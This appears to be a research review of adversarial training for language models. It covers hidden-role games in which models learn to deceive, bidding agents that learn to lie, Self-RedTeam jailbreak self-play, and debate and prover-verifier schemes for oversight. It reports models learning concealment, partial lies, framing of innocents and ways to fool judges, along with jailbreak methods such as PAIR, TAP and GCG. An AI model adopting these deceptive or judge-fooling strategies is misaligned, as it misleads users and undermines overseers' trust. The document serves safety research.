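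The majority's new skills depended less on the opponent. Seers announced what they had found in 63 per cent of their speeches, up from 35 per cent after imitation, and villagers voted unanimously in 64 per cent of rounds, also up from 35. Sharing evidence and voting together help against any werewolf, even if nobody gets better at detecting lies. Some of this teamwork was crude. In one game, three villagers repeated most of the Seer's speech word for word before they and the Seer voted out a werewolf. A werewolf that learned to pose as the Seer might exploit this habit, but the opponents were frozen, so they could not learn to do so.

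The hidden players changed how they deceived. They accused someone they knew to be innocent in 34 per cent of their speeches, up from 22 per cent after imitation, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 per cent. According to He and colleagues, the agents came to prefer accusations that nobody could disprove from the record of the game. However, the count of false statements excludes Undercover, where hidden players described the other side's word as their own in half their speeches after 180 updates.

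Sixty more updates raised the win rate in the practised games to 86 per cent but lowered it in the test games to 45 per cent. The loss was mainly in the hidden roles. Spies in Resistance went from winning 52 of 60 games to winning 27, because they often failed to sabotage missions.

### Fewer falsehoods, more concealment

He and colleagues used AI-LieDar to test whether these habits appeared outside the games. AI-LieDar is a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. A partial lie conceals the problem or evades the question. The table gives percentages of about 290 conversations.

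| Stage of training | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Reinforcement learning replaced falsehoods with partial lies and did not significantly change how often the model told the truth. The shift resembles the one in the games, so some of the learned deception probably carried over. With a partial lie, the customer may still believe that the zip works, and evasion is harder to prove than a false statement. An evaluation that counted only false statements would have shown an improvement in honesty.

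The test does not show which part of the training was responsible, because the model had played both sides. Training one copy only as the majority and another only as the hidden side would help separate the effects.

### What a win or a loss can teach

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found that models learned little when rewarded only for the final result. They trained one player in each of six games, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In Avalon, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39.

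They attribute this to using a single number to score every speech and vote in a game. A villager may identify both werewolves and lose because nobody listened, or reason badly and win because the others did not. The Assassin role in Avalon supports this explanation. If the good side completes its missions, the Assassin can still win by naming Merlin, the good player who knows who is evil. The Assassin's result therefore depends largely on one inference, and a model that always played this role improved steadily. It also said less and less in the earlier rounds, which had little effect on its reward.

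He and colleagues succeeded with a similar reward, probably because imitation had already taught their model to play competently. Their runs with smaller batches also improved, so the large batches were not essential. Neither team isolated the effect of imitation on later learning.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded more specific skills. In one set of experiments, they rewarded a model for working out hidden roles from the record of a game. The accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from about 55 to 78 per cent in Avalon. In Werewolf, it improved most on later days, when there was more evidence to combine.

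Other experiments rewarded models for influencing other players. In a short version of Werewolf, the model played the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf does. The model chose an innocent player and earned reward when others voted for that player and spared the werewolf, so it was directly trained to frame innocent players. All five models improved, by between 2 and 29 percentage points.

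In Avalon, the other players voted on a proposed team, read one message from the model and voted again. Training made the final vote match the model's intended outcome 11 to 21 points more often. Comparing the two votes helps separate the message's effect from what the players would have done anyway.

Finally, the researchers combined both kinds of reward and trained all the good players in a game together. In nine-player Werewolf, the good side's win rate rose from about 10 per cent to over 95. The trained players also won between 72 and 96 per cent of their games against nine different models playing the werewolves. The win rate is not a fully independent test, however. Winning itself earned no reward, but players received bonuses for events such as voting out a werewolf, which is how the village wins.

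Trying to persuade other players without estimating their roles can lower an agent's chance of winning. When Zhang and colleagues instructed untrained Qwen3-4B villagers to plan how to sway others, the villagers' win rate fell from 21 to 12 per cent. When the villagers also had to estimate everyone's role, it rose to 34 per cent. The researchers warn that rewarding persuasion may increase an agent's influence without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. They suggest constraints such as truthfulness and consent, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues trained for honesty by penalizing misleading beliefs directly.

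### The Bidding Arena

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, studied agents that adapt by rewriting their own instructions. In their Bidding Arena, two agents compete for a contract in one of 50 scenarios. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, plays both the client and the auditor. As the client, it sees only what the bidders say. As the auditor, it compares their statements with private profiles of what each bidder can deliver.

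In one scenario, a client wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder can do the job for $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly claim to meet the client's terms, so both have a strong reason to lie.

The six models, all from 2025, made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 per cent of sessions even when their instructions did not mention deception. Permission to lie raised this to between 90 and 98 per cent. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a game about sustainability, where 44 per cent of agents' declared intentions were false without permission to lie and 65 per cent with it.

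A bidder adapted by reviewing one session, drawing a lesson from it and revising its written strategy once; its weights did not change. Among agents without permission to lie, the share of sessions containing a false claim rose to between 90 and 98 per cent. Averaged over the six models, the share of messages containing a false claim rose from 48 to 63 per cent, and the win rate rose from 6 to 37 per cent.

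These figures are inconsistent in two ways, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The client has to choose one of two bidders, so win rates should average 50 per cent across the two seats, but the reported rates before adaptation are 12 per cent or less in both. Each bidder also sent one message per session, so the share of sessions with a lie should equal the share of messages with one, but for Qwen the two figures are 88 and 52 per cent. Even if the reported improvement is right, the rise in both lies and wins does not show that the lies won the contracts, because a revised strategy may simply produce a better pitch.

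Ying and colleagues also compared three kinds of guidance for the revision, using three of the models and ten scenarios. They told the agent to improve as it saw fit (neutral guidance), recommended honesty, or recommended deception. The bidding instructions allowed lying in all three cases.

Gemini won every contract after honesty guidance, while Kimi won 90 per cent after deception guidance. But the "honest" agents still made false claims in about 40 per cent of their messages, so the experiment never tested a truly honest bidder. By the paper's measure, Gemini and Kimi made more than five separate false claims per session under honesty guidance, compared with fewer than four under neutral guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but their measure counts false claims.

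In the transfer test, agents applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine new ones. Unadapted agents won 11 to 22 per cent of the time. Gemini and Qwen won all nine after deception guidance, while Qwen won 67 per cent after honesty guidance. This is some evidence that deceptive strategies transfer better, although the gap for Qwen is only three scenarios.

The agents faced new scenarios but the same client, GPT-4o. People agreed with its choice of winner in 96 per cent of 50 sessions, so its judgement was not eccentric, but the agents may still have learned what persuades GPT-4o in particular. That would fit the results from the hidden-role games, which suggest that learned deception transfers more easily to new situations than to new targets. Spies did well in Resistance, a game they had not practised, against Gemma, the model they had trained against, but the hidden side gained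 nothing against Qwen3.8.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, changed the weights of two eight-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, by training them on whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred. With the better-performing of their two training methods, false product claims rose from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent of Qwen's sales pitches and from 2.3 to 2.6 per cent of Llama's. Disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent for Llama. Competition usually made the models less honest, but the rates stayed far below those in the Bidding Arena, perhaps because a seller can describe an ordinary product truthfully and still make the sale.

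### Is deception evolutionarily stable?

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, the few who use a different one do worse. Testing this would require putting a few honest bidders into a population of liars and comparing how the two groups do. Ying and colleagues instead let one bidder revise its strategy once, which shows at most that a bidder has an incentive to lie.

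Whether lying is stable should depend on how often clients catch it. Suppose a client catches and rejects each liar with probability *c*. An honest bidder loses to an uncaught liar, and otherwise evenly matched bidders each win half the time. The table shows how often each kind of bidder wins.

| Population | A liar wins | An honest bidder wins |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all liars | (1 − *c*²)/2 | *c* |
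| Nearly all honest | 1 − *c* | 1/2 |

Lying is stable if *c* is below about 41 per cent, and honesty is stable if *c* is above 50 per cent. Between those values, each strategy can spread when it is rare, so both persist. The client in the Bidding Arena never finds out whether a bidder delivered, which keeps *c* low. Real clients notice when a website is a week late, and they can tell others.

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, compared newcomers with residents. They gave copies of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model neutral, benevolent or deceptive instructions and let them exchange messages. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, deceivers averaged 1.45 points a round with one another, while a benevolent newcomer among them averaged 1.68, so deception was unstable. Among benevolent agents, the residents averaged 1.90 and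 a deceptive newcomer 1.63.

The result reversed in a game where four agents choose between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution so that apples keep growing. A lone deceiver among three benevolent agents averaged 7.13 points to their 1.38, often by promising to clean and then harvesting. Without messages, its lead shrank to 3.76 against 2.14. A lone benevolent agent among three deceivers scored 0.79 to their 3.32. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that a victim in the prisoner's dilemma can stop cooperating with the liar, while cleaning benefits everyone, including the agent that lied about doing its share.

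*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also found that the type of agent that prevailed depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, while in the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their payoff took over. The agents' characters were fixed, so the experiments show which characters would spread through a population but not which would emerge from training.

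### Liars and their listeners

Before language models are trained on these games, liars tend to have the advantage. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, ran 100 games of Werewolf between models without such training. The werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and the rest ended without a winner. Players were 52 per cent accurate at judging whether statements were deceptive, and they suspected the Seer and the Doctor, both on the villagers' side, more than they suspected the werewolves. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret because speakers labelled their own statements as deceptive or not, and villagers often labelled mere caution as deceptive.

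Better listeners do not necessarily fix this. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced the game to a mafioso, a detective who knows the mafioso's identity, and a villager who must decide which of them to believe. They fitted 14,000 games with the formula

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The mafioso's skill at deceiving is *m*, the detective's skill at conveying the truth is *d*, and *v* measures how strongly the villager responds to the difference between them. Raising *v* from 1 to 2 cuts the mafioso's chance from 27 to 12 per cent if the detective is better by 1, but raises it from 73 to 88 per cent if the mafioso is better by 1. A more responsive villager therefore helps the majority only when the detective is more convincing than the mafioso. This may be why training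 Seers to speak up helped the majority so much in He and colleagues' games.

Agents can also learn to fool their opponents without winning more often in the end. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) trained small neural networks to play soldiers in a rescue game and gave the assassin a bonus for misleading others about its role. The rescuers became worse at identifying roles than if they had relied only on the number of players on each team. They learned more slowly than they did without the bonus, but eventually won as often. Without the bonus, the assassin did not learn to deceive. Language models needed no such bonus in the hidden-role games, probably because they could already lie.

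The evidence on training favours detectors over liars, but only when the liars don't change. The successful runs froze the opposing side, so nobody has yet tested the prediction, made by the critic of ozb's proposal, that each new trick would work until others learned to spot it. Rerunning the hidden-role experiments with trained deceivers as the unfamiliar opponents would be a fairer test.

People have to detect lies without such training. If learned deception works best on the kind of victim it was practised on, models that learn from human approval are practising on the people they will later serve. Practising on simulated people may also be enough to learn what works on real ones. El and Zou trained a model to sell to simulated customers, then showed real people its pitches alongside those of the untrained model. The real people preferred the trained model's pitch in 56 per cent of 925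 comparisons. This result measures persuasion, and most of the pitches were truthful, but a model could learn persuasive falsehoods in the same way.

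## One model trained as both attacker and defender

Some safety training lets both sides learn at once, unlike the successful runs in the hidden-role games. The attacker tries to get harmful help from a language model, and the defender tries to withhold it. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained a single model to play both roles. They call the method Self-RedTeam, after red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

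### Why fixed attacks go stale

Developers usually collect harmful requests, train the model to refuse them, and start again when people find new ones that it answers. The model learns to recognize those requests, but may still answer the same request disguised in an unfamiliar way. An attacker trained against a fixed defender has a similar problem, because it can find one trick that works and keep repeating it.

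In self-play, a trick stops earning reward once the defender learns to resist it. The attacker then has to find another, which gives the defender something new to learn. This kind of arms race, which the critic of ozb's simulated society saw as a flaw, supplies the training material here.

### One training step

1. The program draws requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half are harmful, and half are harmless but resemble harmful ones.
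2. The model, playing the attacker, rewrites half of each kind. It disguises the harmful requests and makes the harmless ones look suspicious. The rest go to the defender unchanged.
3. The same model, now playing the defender, answers every request. In both roles it reasons privately before it writes, and neither role sees the other's reasoning.
4. A separate judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal.
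5. The program turns these labels into rewards, adjusts them separately for each role, and updates the shared weights. Liu and colleagues found the separate adjustment important because the two roles have opposite goals.

The table shows the main rewards if harmfulness and refusal each count for 1 point.

| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | 0 | 0 |
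| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | 2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | 2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Without harmless requests, the defender could earn full reward by refusing everything. Both roles also earn reward for following the required format, and the attacker earns reward for keeping the original request's intent. The attacker writes before it sees any reply, so any model it has of the defender is implicit in their shared weights.

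### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two roles reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender replies safely to every request, as judged by the reward model. The proof uses a simpler reward, in which an unsafe reply earns the defender −1, a refusal earns 0, and any other safe reply earns 0 or more. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's.

1. Suppose that some request gets an unsafe reply at equilibrium.
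2. The attacker could send that request every time and hold the defender to −1. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender must be averaging −1.
3. But the defender could refuse everything and average 0. It would gain by switching, so this cannot be an equilibrium.

The proof assumes that the defender gives one fixed reply to each request, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an unsafe reply is worth −1, and the best safe reply is a refusal worth 0 for some requests and a good answer worth 1 for others. If the defender answered a request of the second kind unsafely 40 per cent of the time, it would average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on that request. The attacker would do better to send a request on which the defender can earn only 0, so the unsafe replies could persist at equilibrium. The rewards in the table avoid this problem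 because the best reply to every request earns 2, so the attacker would gain by sending any request that had some chance of an unsafe reply.

A more serious gap is that training may never reach the equilibrium. An equilibrium defender has to withstand every attacker, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by Liu and colleagues still gave harmful replies to 37 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised test requests. They see it as encouraging that nearly all the defender's replies to its own attacker were harmless by the end of training. Cai and colleagues describe measuring distance from equilibrium by how much a player could gain by switching to its best response. Applying this measure here would mean training a new attacker against the finished defender.

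The guarantee also depends on the judge. If the judge mistakes a harmful reply for a harmless one, the defender can give that reply even at equilibrium, because the attacker earns nothing by provoking it. Liu and colleagues checked whether their model had only learned to score well with WildGuard. The model also improved under other judges, and training with a newer judge improved 8 of 11 safety scores. These results make it unlikely that the gains only reflect WildGuard's mistakes, but they don't rule out mistakes that the judges share.

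The judge's method can matter more than whether the attacker learns. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate attacker and defender in a system called AdvGame, with a judge that chose the better of two replies. The defender gave harmful replies to 8.5 per cent of WildJailbreak's disguised requests. When the attacker learned only to follow the format and not to attack better, the figure was 16.6 per cent. When the judge scored each reply separately, it was 30.8 per cent, even though the scores during training looked better. Paulus and colleagues think models exploit such scores more easily.

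*TriPlay-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains the judge along with the attacker and defender. This may produce a better judge, but training it still requires some signal that identifies its errors.

### Self-play against training one side

The table compares versions of the 14-billion-parameter model. "Examples" means extra training on the original model's answers to ordinary requests. All figures are percentages. The last column shows how often a judge preferred each version's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

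| Training | Harmful replies, WildJailbreak | Harmful replies, HarmBench | Harmless requests answered | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 74.2 | 13.1 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Defender only | 51.4 | 8.3 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Self-play | 27.2 | 4.6 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
| Defender only, with examples | 50.5 | 8.4 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Self-play, with examples | 37.2 | 6.4 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

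Without the examples, ordinary helpfulness fell sharply under both methods, so self-play was not the main cause. The cause may be the reward, which checks only that an answer is harmless and not a refusal, so a useless answer to a harmless request gets the same reward as a good one. Adding the examples restored the quality of conversation but lost some of the safety gain. Even with the examples, the self-play model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 80 to 74 per cent, although its score on a broad knowledge test did not change.

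Self-play's advantage was less consistent in other models. With the examples, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen and eight-billion-parameter Llama models did no better than their defender-only versions on HarmBench, but did better on WildJailbreak. The paper's headline improvement of up to 95 per cent is for undisguised requests, where the share of the Llama model's replies that were harmful fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent.

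The baseline may also make self-play look better than it is. The defender-only model appears to have trained on WildJailbreak's plain requests, while the self-play defender also trained on disguised ones. Some of the difference could therefore come from exposure to disguised requests rather than from an attacker that adapts. Paulus and colleagues' test is more informative here, because both of their attackers rewrote requests but only one learned to attack better. Training the attacker roughly halved harmful replies on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench, where they fell from 5.1 to 4.7 per cent.

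### Do the attacks stay varied?

Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8 per cent more diverse than those produced by training only the attacker, measured by how little the attacks resembled one another in meaning. Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each method by tactic. The attacker trained alone used one tactic, embedding the request in a detailed scenario, 86 per cent of the time. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks.

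The main benefit seems to be avoiding this collapse, since a Llama model's attacks after self-play were only about 4 per cent more diverse than before. It is also unclear how much diversity helps the defender. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks, yet on the larger Qwen model the resulting defender was about as safe as the one trained with private reasoning. (On Llama, the version without it refused nearly half of harmless requests.)

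Later experiments suggest that an adapting defender may only postpone the collapse. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues trained separate attackers and defenders together with GRPO, and the attacks still narrowed to a few ways of framing a request. Two techniques for keeping the attacker's wording varied did not solve the problem. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that three attackers each lost more than a third of their original diversity over 24 updates, while their attacks succeeded more often.

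In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava compared an adapting defender with a frozen one. After 12 updates, the attacker facing the adapting defender had kept 89 per cent of its diversity, while the one facing the frozen defender had kept 50 per cent. In these single runs, the adapting defender delayed the loss of diversity but didn't prevent it. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 training steps, so their attacker might also have lost diversity in a longer run, although they used a different algorithm and reward.

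More varied defenders may help more. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker model at OpenAI with about as much computing power as the company uses for reinforcement learning on its main models. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When it faced many defenders that resisted different attacks, it learned to look for each one's weakness. Similarly, Weis and colleagues' agents learned to adapt to their co-players in a varied pool.

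### New attackers

Paulus and colleagues also tested a seven-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model against attacks it had not been trained against. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench requests for which each attack succeeded. PAIR and TAP use a language model to repeatedly revise a readable request, while GCG uses the defender's internal workings to search for text that weakens its refusals.

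| Attack | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| AdvGame's trained attacker | 55.6 | 40.9 | 11.3 |

Self-RedTeam still showed gains, but they were modest against readable attacks. For PAIR, Liu and colleagues had reported a larger fall, from 30.5 to 18.5 per cent. AdvGame did much better against three of the four attacks, though its defender had trained against one of those attackers. AdvGame also used far more computing power, with runs of up to 48 hours on 16 processors, compared with two to four hours on four for Self-RedTeam. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether AdvGame did better because it used separate models.

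The 14-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam model was trained only on single exchanges, and attacks that spread a request over several turns still succeeded against it in 66 per cent of cases, down from 76. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) applies self-play to multi-turn attacks and reports that their success rate fell by 68 and 53 per cent on two benchmarks, but the attacker in that test was an untrained model.

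Other work tests defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defender alongside an evolving attacker, then tested it on two new sets of attacks designed to adapt to it. On one set, 8.1 per cent of attacks succeeded, compared with 18.9 per cent against the best rival defence. This is better evidence than a fixed benchmark can give, because the attacks were unfamiliar to the defender and aimed at it.

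OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red then succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of its attempts against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, which were not part of the training. None of the attacks that people had written for the competition worked. Neither test shows how GPT-5.6 would fare against a new attacker that had time to study it, because GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks and people wrote the competition attacks for older models.

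### The cost of sharing weights

Using one model for both roles saves memory, and Liu and colleagues hope it helps a model find its own blind spots. But what the model learns in one role can interfere with the other. One Llama model refused about 25 per cent of requests to write attacks, apparently because its caution as a defender carried over. The Qwen models almost never refused.

The opposite problem, that users could prompt the defender to write harmful attacks, is more worrying. Paulus and colleagues argue that this ability makes a model necessarily unsafe as a defender. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest blocking prompts that resemble the attacker's instructions, monitoring what the model writes, and restricting who can download it. With two models, developers could release the defender and keep the attacker private. *ACEA* (2026) lists later systems that use one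 model and others that use two, including some that separate the roles to avoid conflicts in training.

### Resistance to misuse

Self-RedTeam trains the defender to follow its developers' rules even when a user wants something else. This resistance to misuse is only one part of alignment. The defender doesn't learn to be honest, because a false but harmless answer earns full reward. On a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy hardly changed, from 51.8 to 51.2 per cent. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the model shares its developers' goals. The judge never sees the model's private reasoning, so a model that refused only to earn reward would score as well as one that aimed to prevent harm.

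The attacker role rewards deception. A disguised request succeeds if the defender treats it as harmless but would otherwise have refused it, which is close to Ward and colleagues' definition of deception. The model that users receive has practised this in one of its two roles. Liu and colleagues do not test whether it becomes more deceptive outside the game. One way to find out would be to use He and colleagues' conversations, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news.

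## Debaters, provers and verifiers trained against each other

Self-RedTeam's defender could earn full reward for a false answer, provided it was harmless. Researchers have designed other games in which honesty should be the winning strategy. One agent makes a claim or solves a problem, an opponent gains from any weakness in it, and a less capable judge decides the outcome. Because the judge's verdict determines the reward, an agent that fools the judge is deceiving its trainer.

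### How a debate narrows down a lie

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training two copies of a model to argue in front of a human. Each states an answer to a question, then they take turns making short statements. The human decides which one gave the most true, useful information, and the game is zero-sum. After training, developers can use the model's answers without running debates.

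Each debater has to anticipate the other's rebuttals. In one of the paper's examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice had foreseen that answer, she would have looked for a better objection or a better destination. A single agent trained to persuade the same judge would have no opponent to point out what the judge had overlooked.

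The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. Neither has to defend a falsehood, because both may give the same answer.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a debate can expose a lie. Suppose Alice says that there are 12 primes from 1 to 32, when there are 11. She must say how many are in each half of the range. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and they repeat the process on that half.

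| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–32 | 12 | 11 | 6 in 1–16, 6 in 17–32 |
| 17–32 | 6 | 5 | 3 in 17–24, 3 in 25–32 |
| 25–32 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 25–28, 2 in 29–32 |
| 25–28 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 25–26, 1 in 27–28 |
| 27–28 | 1 | 0 | 1 for 27, 0 for 28 |

The judge only has to check Alice's addition and notice that 27 is 3 × 9. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but two correct counts can't add up to a wrong total, so Bob can always pick a half with a wrong count. Five halvings reduce a range of 32 numbers to a single number, and 30 would do the same for a range of about a billion.

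Irving and colleagues proved that a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which two players argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. The judge saw only the six pixels that the players revealed. It could identify 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9 per cent of debates. This fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. The players chose their moves by search and did not learn, so the experiment shows that honesty can win this game, but not that training would lead to honesty. Irving and colleagues worried that training might instead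 cycle, with honest debaters forgetting how to expose lies until lying worked again.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the debate about primes because he could tell which half was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test the number and learn that the claim is false, but no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says of each that it contains no factor. One of these ten statements is false, but Bob can only guess which. If Alice divides the range he picks in the same way each round, his chance of picking the false statement every time in a five-round debate is one in 100,000.

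This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, so even a debater of equal ability cannot expose it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after such arguments had arisen unplanned in debate experiments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. The side with the correct answer can then expect the larger payoff without needing unlimited computing power. But this gives up the main advantage of debate, that most of the argument never has to be spelled out.

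### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice receives a small reward that is more likely the more probable Bob thinks her answer is.
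2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. Together they imply a new probability for the main claim. If it has moved in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference, multiplied by the stake for that round. If it has moved the other way, she loses it.
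4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with it at a higher stake.
5. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and the verdict takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob gives a true claim a probability of 0.2, Alice says this is too low, and his probabilities for the subclaims then imply 0.7. She gains 0.5 times the stake. If he instead chooses probabilities for the subclaims that imply his original 0.2, at least one of them must be wrong, and Alice can pursue that subclaim until the human decides.

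In the factoring example, Bob can say that the main claim is certainly false and that exactly one of the ten statements is false, so each is 90 per cent likely to be true. If Alice picks a statement at random and says that 90 per cent is too low, and a judge then reveals the truth, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero. To gain on average, Alice would have to know more than Bob about where the flaw is.

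### What the proof requires

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on how sensitive her argument is to small errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A proof that needs all of its ten steps has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

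Stability matters because Bob can spread a large error over many small ones. He can claim without contradicting himself that a sound ten-step proof must fail, by giving each step a one-in-ten chance of being the only wrong one. Alice can then catch him only in an error of 0.1 on any one step. The stakes therefore rise by a factor of ρ each round, so that what she gains by catching the small error makes up for what she lost from the large one.

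If the argument divides into subclaims *d* times, the two main results are:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, honesty earns her an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy that Alice uses, Bob has a reply that limits her average to her probability of being right times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. This holds even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated.

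Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. This corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then plays its best response. When Alice commits first, she answers nearly every question correctly.

An honest Alice may lose if her only arguments are unstable, so the method errs towards rejecting true claims. Even for stable arguments, the reward for honesty can be tiny. If *d* is 5, training needs on the order of 1,000 debates (4⁵) to get a useful signal when ρ is 4, and 100,000 (10⁵) when ρ is 10.

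Bob's reply may also be expensive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his computing needs as comparable to Alice's, but their upper bound includes a factor of 2³*q*, with 3*q* as the exponent and *q* as the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's reply using the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. And it takes the human's verdicts on the smallest claims as correct. (An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The version of July 2026 corrects it.)

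Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages of text. Both started from a Llama model with one billion parameters, and larger models stood in for the human. Training did not make the agents more truthful; they exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn. The mismatch may be real, but such a small model would struggle to divide up these arguments at all. The estimator also learned directly from the larger models' verdicts rather than from the payoffs in the theorem, so the experiment only partly tests the method.

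### Helpful and sneaky provers

Prover-verifier games also train the judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) used them to make solutions to school mathematics problems easier to check. One GPT-4-family model played both a helpful prover, rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover, rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced it. In the main experiment, the verifier was a separate model with a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

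Each round began by training a new verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers. The prover then trained against it until the sneaky solutions were as convincing as the helpful ones. Unlike a debate judge, the verifier never saw two opposing arguments side by side. Training required known answers, so the method can't be applied directly to questions nobody can answer yet.

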